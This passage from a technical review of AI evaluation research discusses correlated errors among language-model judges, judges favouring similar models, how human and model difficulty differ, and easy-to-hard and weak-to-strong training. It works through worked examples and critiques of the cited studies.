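Changing the prompt wording, the label order or the randomness of the answers had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different families helped little, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent vote.

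Comparing the panel with the best judge is a demanding test, because finding the best judge takes labelled items. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so using the panel instead of a randomly chosen judge would improve accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

### Hard items, contested labels or shared mistakes

Kohli argues that the models' errors overlap far more than item difficulty can explain. One piece of evidence is that ten human labels per item, drawn from the 100 available, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. Those figures imply an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 for people, against 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

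This comparison favours people because its answer key is the most common human label for each item. People can therefore never all make the same mistake on an item, and on the two-option test at most half of them can be wrong. The models can all be wrong on the same item, and these shared errors raise their correlation most. A fairer comparison would need correct answers that do not come from a vote of the same people.

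Kohli also tested the role of difficulty, using human disagreement as an outside measure of it. The software experiments had no such measure. The simulation behind the table already lets each judge make more errors on items that people disagreed about. Kohli divided the items into three groups by the amount of human disagreement and estimated each judge's errors separately in each group. On MNLI, this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from an independent vote. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

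That conclusion depends on the measure of difficulty. Items within each of the three groups can still differ greatly in difficulty. With ten groups, the share explained on MNLI doubled to 13.5%, and across the three tests 66% to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained. Human disagreement also measures ambiguity more than difficulty. People may readily agree about a sentence whose wording is awkward for every language model, in which case the unexplained part would include real difficulty that is specific to models. The result is good evidence that human disagreement does not explain the overlap, but weaker evidence that the models share defects rather than finding the same items hard.

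Contested labels are a further problem. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel. When nine judges all prefer the second most popular reading of an ambiguous sentence, they are scored as making nine matching errors, even though their reading may be a reasonable minority view.

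Contested labels can't fully explain this, though. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

As on the leaderboards, even a few faulty answer keys can make independent judges' errors look correlated. Suppose 3% of the keys on a two-option test are wrong, and nine judges make independent mistakes on 5% of the items. Their measured error correlation is then 0.33, and the formula gives 2.5 effective votes instead of 9. But their majority vote would still match about 97% of the keys. Kohli's panel matched 92.7% on RewardBench, so faulty keys alone could explain its errors only if about 7% of the keys were wrong.

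*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models diagnose what students had misunderstood in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and labels that people had agreed on. The models evidently shared an interpretation of the excerpts that differed from the human one. Their agreement therefore can't replace a check against human labels, whichever interpretation is better.

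*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The models judged essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated. On all seven collections with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people, despite their different designs.

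Rao and Callison-Burch then examined Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven collections. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these 84 items. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. The Decider's rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors.

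Some of the overlap may come from rules that were available to the human raters but not to the judges. In a collection of learners' essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put at most 4% there. Disagreement among the raters may also have contributed. In the collections with several raters per item, they had split on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Shared training data is another possible cause, since the Decider was trained partly on examples that a GPT-5.6 model had labelled. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that a model with a new design can still make the same errors as other models.

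### When a panel beats its members

The number of effective votes does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. In both of Chen's sets of four items, shown earlier, the models are worth three effective votes, but the majority is right on one true-or-false claim in the first set and three in the second. That number depends on an average over pairs of judges, which doesn't show how often more than half the judges fail the same item.

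A panel with few effective votes can therefore still do well. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made by combining seven models from different developers with three prompts each, to check whether the descriptions of 12,726 products supported particular facts, such as a colour or a weight. The average error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's panel on AlphaNLI. But the majority vote was right on 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

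Most of the gain came from using different models. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 when they used the same model and 0.34 when they used different models. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Mixing families helped more clearly here than in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison here was with the same model given another prompt, not with a different model from the same family.

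Scarinci and colleagues established the correct answers in a way that favoured the panel. Each product had a label from the program that generated the dataset. If the panel's majority vote matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, they accepted the label without human review. An expert decided the rest. The panel is therefore right by definition on the accepted products, and any single judge that disagreed with it on those counts as wrong.

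An audit of 400 accepted products implies that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's score to about 93%. The best judge's score could rise or fall. If that judge was right on half of the affected products and shared the panel's error on the other half, its score would stay at 92.1% and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to about one.

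The same audit found no errors among 100 products on which all 21 judges agreed, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. That is well below the 9.1% among Kohli's unanimous items. Whether a product description mentions a colour is usually a clearer question than whether one sentence implies another, so agreement may be stronger evidence that the judges are right when the question is about product descriptions.

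The members' accuracy also matters, since weaker models often outvoted a stronger one in Chen's trios. Chen reduced this problem in another comparison, which used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. One vote combined answers from three different models, and the other combined three answers from the best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers, which corresponds to 1.6 and 1.2 effective votes, respectively.

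The mixed vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing the data. On a mathematics test where different models' errors correlated at 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Diversity seems to help when the members are about equally good, but the evidence comes from a small group of models and mostly from one test.

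The comparison also suggests that asking one model several times is a poor substitute for asking several models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness, using 50 answers to each question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of graduate science questions. Its most common answer was right on 52% of those questions, only slightly more than the 48% for all the questions. Self-agreement was a better sign of correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose answers varied more.

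### Higher scores for similar models

Developers also use judges to compare models, and here shared errors can change the ranking. Kim and colleagues studied a simple case in which a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge then gives a model credit when both are right and when both give the same wrong answer. It gives no credit when the model is right and the judge is wrong. So

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share with the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge wrong)

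In a hypothetical example, a judge that is right on 80% of the questions scores three models, one of which is related to it. When the judge and an unrelated model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average Kim and colleagues measured on HELM. For the related model, the figure is 90%.

| Model | True accuracy | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Model right, judge wrong | Judged accuracy |
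|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 60% | 15% | 9% | 5% | 64% |
| Weaker, related to the judge | 60% | 15% | 13.5% | 5% | 68.5% |
| Stronger, unrelated | 90% | 8% | 4.8% | 12% | 82.8% |

The true gap between the strongest and the weaker models is 30 points, but the judge's scores put it at 19 points for the unrelated model and 14 for the judge's own relative. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 80% with this judge. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated models more accurate than themselves. The overrating was often greatest for models from the same developer as the judge or with the same base architecture.

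Goel and colleagues tested a more common arrangement, in which the judge reads another model's answer and decides whether it is right. Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, without seeing the reference answers. The researchers measured similarity with CAPA on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models resemble good judges more closely and also deserve higher scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. It tended to be lower for the larger judges.

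The bias can reverse the ranking of two models. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it marked 67% of Llama's answers as correct and 71% of the small Qwen model's.

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers favouring candidates who resemble them, but it can arise without favouritism, because a judge that holds a false belief will accept an answer based on the same belief, whoever wrote it. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because the study controlled for accuracy using the multiple-choice results and not the written answers that the judges graded. If some models write better answers than their multiple-choice scores suggest, part of the remaining correlation could reflect the quality of their answers.

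Leaving a judge's own answers out of a leaderboard, as some do, therefore doesn't remove the bias, because closely related models and other similar ones still benefit. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers. This works for tests with an answer key, but it is hardest for models that are better than both their judges and the people who write the keys.

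## Human difficulty, model difficulty and training on easy questions

Human supervisors, like model judges, can label an answer reliably only if they can solve the item or check a solution. One plan for supervising models that are better than their supervisors is therefore to have people label the items they find easy, train the model on those labels, and hope that the training carries over to harder items. Researchers call this carry-over easy-to-hard generalization.

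How difficult a question is depends on who is answering it, so training on easy questions involves two kinds of "easy". The questions have to be easy for people, or the labels will be wrong. But how far the training carries over may depend on how hard the questions are for the model.

### Hopeful early results

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the plan on four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to university-level science and mathematics. They sorted the questions by six human measures, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models' errors. They then compared a model's accuracy on hard items with no training, after training on easy items, and after training on hard items:

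supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with none)

A value of 100% means easy items were as useful as hard ones. For Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, the result was usually between 70% and 100%. "Training" often meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The other methods used 160 examples. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has.

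The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, examples from the eighth grade (age 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the performance gap, and examples from the third grade (age 8 to 9) recovered 57%.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained models to check solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. The checkers learned from the three easier levels, then scored another model's attempts, and those scores served as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model trained this way could outperform models trained on human solutions or final answers from all five levels. The approach assumes that people label the easy problems well.

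### Difficulty for thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion after measuring difficulty by models' results alone. They fitted the one-parameter IRT model to public leaderboard results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They rejected more elaborate versions because these gave odd results. One version rated questions that no model had answered correctly as moderately difficult.

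The difficulty estimates were stable. Using only a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking of items, with a correlation of at least 0.998. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used for the estimates, also did worse on the items rated as harder.

Kordi and colleagues then compared this ranking with human measures of difficulty.

| Dataset | Content | Models | Rank correlation with human measures |
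|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | Weakly positive for all measures |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5,870 | 0.49 for number of reasoning steps |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4,437 | −0.08 for number of reasoning steps |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in 14 subjects | 4,359 | Mostly absent or negative; −0.28 for answer length |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 0.42 for question length |
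| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 4,433 | −0.13 for answer length |

The paper's text also gives a correlation of 0.56 for answer length in MATH, but one of its captions describes the answer-length correlations as consistently negative, so the 0.56 value is uncertain.

Some questions are much harder or easier for models than their grade level suggests. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forward is in the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about dams and sediment is in the easiest. The hardest tenth also includes a high-school question about the smallest sample a pollster needs. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a solver has to remember to round up. Having 1,536 as a plausible wrong option may make the question hard for people too, whatever its grade level.

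One weakness of the comparison is that none of the human measures records how many people get an item right. A grade level shows when pupils study a topic, and the length of a question or answer is only a rough sign of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues also used only the hardest level of MATH, and restricting the range lowers correlations. For example, if a human measure and model difficulty both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.6 across all problems, their correlation within the hardest fifth by the human measure would be about 0.33.

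Weak correlations are also compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell as each of their human difficulty measures rose. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and a model answers half of all items correctly. It would get about 59% of the items right in the easiest 30% by the human measure, and 41% in the hardest 30%. So a human measure can predict a model's average score on a large group of items even if it is nearly useless for predicting the result on a single item.

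### Training on one band at a time

To test how far training carries over, Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bands of model difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one band at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bands and recorded how much its accuracy had changed since before training.

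Training mostly improved accuracy on neighbouring difficulty bands. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth of questions improved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on other easy bands, but the benefit faded quickly and performance was poor from about the middle of the scale upwards. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest bands got worse at easy questions. When training and test difficulty were far apart, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training.

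The pattern varied between datasets, and training on any band of ARC changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, the benefit spread moderately well among the Qwen models but hardly at all among the Llama models. Some bands were also small. A tenth of MuSR is about 76 questions, not many more than the 55 or fewer per band in two other datasets. Kordi and colleagues left those two out of the main results because the models showed no clear sign of learning from them.

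### Why the results differ

The two papers use different scores, which explains part of the conflict. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard items right without training, 51% after training on hard items and 50.8% after training on easy ones. Easy training has recovered 80% of the gain from hard training, which looks good by Hase and colleagues' score, but it has raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, which looks negligible by Kordi and colleagues' score. The different scores can't explain the cases in which easy training made a model worse, because Hase and colleagues' score would also be negative in those cases whenever hard training helped.

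Kordi and colleagues think the earlier papers' reliance on human difficulty is one reason for the conflict. If human and model difficulty are only weakly related, training on items that are easy for people means training on many that are hard for models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with their model-based measure. Their bands were wider, though, with 30% of the items in each, so easy and hard items were closer in difficulty than those at the two ends of a ten-band scale. Both papers found that training carries over less well as this distance grows.

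The training method probably matters at least as much. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, adjusting all of a model's weights to reproduce the given answers, whereas putting a few examples in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on tasks such as planning. Training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

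Fine-tuning can also make models worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they replaced as many as they could with correct solutions written by models. They kept the original solutions for problems the models couldn't solve, which were probably the hardest. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty in MATH may therefore come from the style of the solutions.

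Reinforcement learning can learn only from problems the model sometimes solves, and *POPE* (2026) found that adding closely related easy problems led to only slow progress on a hard one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on hard problems did better at every difficulty level than models trained on easier ones. In distillation experiments, *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training only on very easy or very hard problems was generally worse than training on a varied mixture.

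No experiment has changed the difficulty measure, the width of the bands and the training method one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A developer would be unwise to assume that labels on easy items are enough, but the evidence does not show that they are useless. Such labels seem most promising for bringing out abilities a model already has and for training checkers, and least promising for fine-tuning a model on a narrow band of easy answers.

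### Word puzzles in English and Dutch

Human success rates give a better comparison than school grades or question length. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, each with results from 10,000 solvers. Solvers make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. The paper tested three model families in 39 configurations, which differed in model size and in how much reasoning the model could do.

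Models tended to miss the same words that people missed, but the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. The exceptions included some common words, such as "data", which people found 91% of the time and the models found only 6% of the time. "Papa" and "ammo" showed the same pattern. Tuck and Verma suggest that unusual letter patterns make a model less likely to produce such words, though they did not test this explanation. No model's final answers contained a forbidden letter, so the models could follow the rule but failed to come up with the words.

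Agreement between models was somewhat higher, at 0.457. Tuck and Verma warn against comparing this figure directly with the others, because it is based on scores for whole puzzles, while the human comparison uses single words. Averaging over a puzzle's dozens of words removes noise and tends to raise a correlation. Qwen3 models also account for 30 of the 39 configurations. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

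A more recent comparison uses Dutch word puzzles. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote three clues for each of 200 Dutch words, with each clue pointing to a different meaning of the word. Each puzzle was attempted by three people. The two who attempted all 200 solved 49.5% and 61.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 88.8%.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 27B |
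|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 33.3% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 41.5% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 55.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, so human failure is a poor sign that a strong model will fail. But those puzzles account for just over half of its errors, and its error rate on them was about six times as high as on the puzzles that all three solved.

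Human success predicted model success less reliably for Gemma 3 27B, the best open model in the test, which failed 44% of the puzzles that all three people solved. Grouping puzzles by human results is also imprecise, because three attempts give little information about a single puzzle's difficulty. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, all three will miss it about a third of the time.

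### Graders with different hard cases

People and models can agree about quality and still have trouble with different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 open model judges of up to 14 billion parameters. Both groups had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

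The researchers fitted an extension of IRT to each group's ratings. It predicts a rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the strictness of the scale for that aspect. They then calculated how far the actual ratings differed from these predictions, and called the average difference for each case its "residual hardness". A case scores high if the three factors predict its ratings poorly.

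The two groups' quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness estimates had a correlation of only 0.09. Between the larger judges and the three expert raters, the quality correlation rose to 0.69 while the hardness correlation stayed at 0.09. By this measure, more cases were hard for the models than for the people on consistency (75% versus 51%), but fewer were on coherence (35% versus 57%).

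Residual hardness can reflect disagreement among raters or a poorly fitting statistical model as well as difficulty, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. It is also noisy when only three experts rate each case, and that noise would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same summaries. The differences between aspects are harder to attribute to noise, because each is based on 1,600 cases.

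Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found a similar mismatch in 890 published results on models that score schoolchildren's short answers. Tasks on which human scorers agreed with one another were not reliably easier for models, and some of the tasks easiest for people were the hardest for models. But all the results come from the same ten scoring tasks, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

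### Human difficulty inside the model

Models nevertheless contain much information about what people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*) trained probes on the internal activity of 60 models as they processed each problem. For competition mathematics, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimated from human results. The best correlation was 0.81 for programming problems and only 0.58 for GSM8K, whose difficulty labels come from other models' results.

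The human and model labels come from different sources and also belong to different problems. GSM8K contains only school mathematics, which may leave less variation to detect. A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), avoids much of this mismatch by using probes to predict both kinds of difficulty from the same internal activity. The predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The probes did better than predictions from the problem's wording or length alone.

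In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated the competition problems into 20 more languages and tested four models. Probes trained in one language predicted human difficulty almost as well in another language (average correlations of 0.76 to 0.78) as in their own (0.80 to 0.85). The signal is therefore not tied to English wording, but the test covers only mathematics and can't show whether the models use the information when they answer.

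Asking a model directly how hard people will find a question is much less informative. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models estimated what percentage of American pupils would answer each mathematics question correctly, and their estimates barely correlated with the real percentages. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed more with one another than with human results and were generally too low. Stronger models did not reliably do better. Asking several models could therefore produce a confident but wrong consensus.

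The length of a model's reasoning is another possible sign of difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models wrote more on items that took people longer, even after accounting for item length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no such general link in tasks with invented words.

Given the probe results, a probe trained on human difficulty labels could warn a supervisor that people would struggle with a problem and may have mislabeled it. But it would be less useful for finding problems the model will fail on, especially those that people find easy.

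### What an overseer can infer from an easy item

A person who finds an item easy and can check the answer will probably label it correctly, even if a model finds it hard. The person can also expect a model to do better, on average, on such items than on items most people fail. Judgements about extreme cases may be more reliable. For example, people could usually tell which images every network would misclassify. But finding one item easy is weak evidence that a particular model will get it right.

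Because human and model difficulty are only weakly correlated, people can label many items that are hard for models. If the correlation is 0.2, about 22% of the items in the easiest 30% for people are in the hardest 30% for models, compared with 30% if the two were unrelated. An overseer could run the model on items that people can label, then choose training items from across the model's whole range of difficulty. This would avoid the narrow difficulty bands that worked badly for Kordi and colleagues.

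Training on easy questions might not prepare a model for problems beyond human ability. A model may get an easy word wrong because of its spelling, and fixing that won't necessarily help it with a long proof. Experiments need known answers, so they can't directly test how well this training works on problems that nobody can label. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

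Measuring errors only on items that people find easy can also make a model look safer than it is. Van Noord and Voors tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 puzzles. Its error rate was 4.7% on the puzzles that all three people solved, 11.2% on the full set, and 27.5% on the puzzles that nobody solved.

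## Training strong models on weaker models' labels

Labelling only easy items keeps the labels accurate but leaves out the hard items. The alternative is to have the supervisor label everything, accept that some labels will be wrong, and hope that a more capable student ends up better than its labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested this idea with small language models in place of human supervisors. For each task, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took three steps:

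1. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new items.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. This copy, the ceiling, shows how well the student could have done.

They scored the result as

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

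A student no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one as good as the ceiling scores 100%. Hase and colleagues' score for easy training has the same form, but 0% means matching a model with no training instead of matching the supervisor.

The models were relatives of GPT-4, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
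|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The preference task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and it had the weakest results.

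### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the label even when the label is wrong. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of the items in a two-way task, and its student keeps 97% of the right labels and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 85.6%. If the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 56% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. It also agrees with the supervisor on 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 89.6% of items, which is more than the supervisor got right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors.

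When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task, but finding the peak requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that also suggest not training for too long. The bounds show that the supervisor's confidence should match how often it is right.

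Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues encouraged students to disagree with the supervisor by adding a term to the training objective that rewards confidence in their own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several methods, and only a confidence term of this kind showed possible signs of helping consistently. The method depends on the student's confident answers being better than the labels, so it can't fix errors that both models make confidently.

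### Where the wrong labels fall

Shared difficulty limits how many wrong labels a student can correct. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items and the ceiling, the same student trained on perfect labels, is wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, 10% of the wrong labels fall on items that the ceiling also misses. With an error correlation of 0.4, 34% do. The student would probably get those items wrong even with perfect labels, so it has little knowledge it could use to correct the wrong ones.

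It also matters whether the wrong labels are scattered or bunched together. If a supervisor mislabels a random 20% of items, about 80% of the labels in any group of similar items are right, and a student that learns the general pattern will learn the right answer. If all the errors fall on one recognisable quarter of the items, 80% of the labels in that quarter are wrong, and the student will mostly learn the wrong answer there. Majority votes among programs fail on hard inputs for the same reason, because the programs' errors are concentrated on those inputs. In preliminary experiments with artificial supervisors, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

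But bunched errors are also easier to predict. A developer who can tell which items the supervisor is likely to get wrong can remove those labels before training.

### Similar supervisors and smaller gains

Goel and colleagues tested whether a student gains less from a supervisor that resembles it. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, using the confidence term. Before training each student, they measured its similarity to its supervisor with CAPA, the score that corrects for accuracy.

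The student improved less on tasks where it was more similar to its supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity is still useful because a developer can measure it before paying for the training.

The accuracy gap may not account for everything that distorts the comparison, because two tasks can have the same gap and very different room for improvement. An untrained student that can barely do a task has the most room to improve, and its answers are unlike any supervisor's because they are almost random. The 180 training runs reuse seven models and 15 tasks, so a significance test that treats the runs as independent would overstate the certainty.

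Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. They say that showing this would require making a model less similar without harming its abilities. Another approach would be to train one student on several supervisors that are equally accurate but make different errors. Burns and colleagues came closer to that design by using artificial supervisors whose errors they chose. If similarity does cause the smaller gains, this kind of training would become less effective over time, because models become more similar as they become more capable.

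The average accuracies show how much the errors overlapped.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels (the ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the ceiling is right | 89.2% |

By these averages, the students recovered 46% of the gap. The supervisor was wrong on 20.8% of items, and the supervisor and the ceiling were both wrong on 10.8%. About half of the wrong labels fell on items that the student would have missed even after training on true labels, compared with the 14% expected if the errors were independent. Some of this overlap arises because certain tasks are harder than others for both models.

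The last two rows also show that the ceiling is not a true upper limit, because the supervisor was right on about 3% of items that the ceiling got wrong.

### What a score of 42.2% means

Goel and colleagues divided the test items into four groups, by whether the supervisor was right and whether the ceiling was right, and measured how accurate the student trained on weak labels was in each group. The student scored 71.9% where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling was right. They attribute this to elicitation, meaning that the weak labels brought out knowledge the student already had. The student scored 42.2% where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, which they say can only come from knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

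That second conclusion is too strong. Burns and colleagues had turned all 22 of their language tasks, including these 15, into two-way choices with each answer correct about half the time. Guessing should therefore score about 50%, which is higher than 42.2%.

The 50% expected from guessing is probably too high a baseline for these items, because they were selected as ones that a copy of the same model, trained on true labels, got wrong. Without any help from the supervisor, the student would probably make many of the same errors and score below 50%. A second ceiling model, trained with a different random seed, would show how repeatable the errors are and therefore how far below 50% to expect. If it got 30% of these items right, the supervisor could account for about 12 points of the student's 42.2%, but if it got 42% right, there would be no sign that the supervisor contributed. Even if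 the whole 42.2% came from the supervisor, it would add only about 1.2 points to the student's overall accuracy, because the group is small.

The 71.9% is better evidence for elicitation because it is well above chance. But the student answered three quarters of all items correctly before training, so it probably already knew some of these answers.

### Gain as disagreement

A mathematical result explains why a student might improve on its labels at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. They measure the distance between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions. A model's error is its distance from the truth, and the misfit is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor. The argument runs as follows:

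1. The student can represent only certain functions. Assume that blending any two of them gives another function in the set, which makes the set convex. This holds if training adjusts only the network's last layer.
2. Training on the supervisor's labels selects the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor.
3. Assume that the truth is also in the set.
4. At the closest point of a convex set, the line to the supervisor and the line to any other point of the set meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's error is then at least the misfit plus the student's error.

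Rearranging gives

supervisor's error − student's error ≥ misfit

The strong model improves on the weak model by at least as much as it fails to match the weak model's labels, because it could have represented the truth, so whatever it fails to reproduce must be error in the labels. A strong model that could represent every function would copy the labels exactly and gain nothing, which is one reason limiting the training can help.

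In experiments on artificial data and three molecular datasets, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. When the student's set of functions is not convex, the paper proves a similar result for blends of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

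However, a student may disagree with its supervisor because it is less accurate. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. Someone who sees only the two models' predictions can't tell whether the student gained or lost accuracy.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this reasoning to a choice among several supervisors. It splits each supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. For example, a supervisor that predicts house prices might overprice old houses and also make errors that depend on the length of the advertisement. A student whose internal features include age but not length would copy only the first error.

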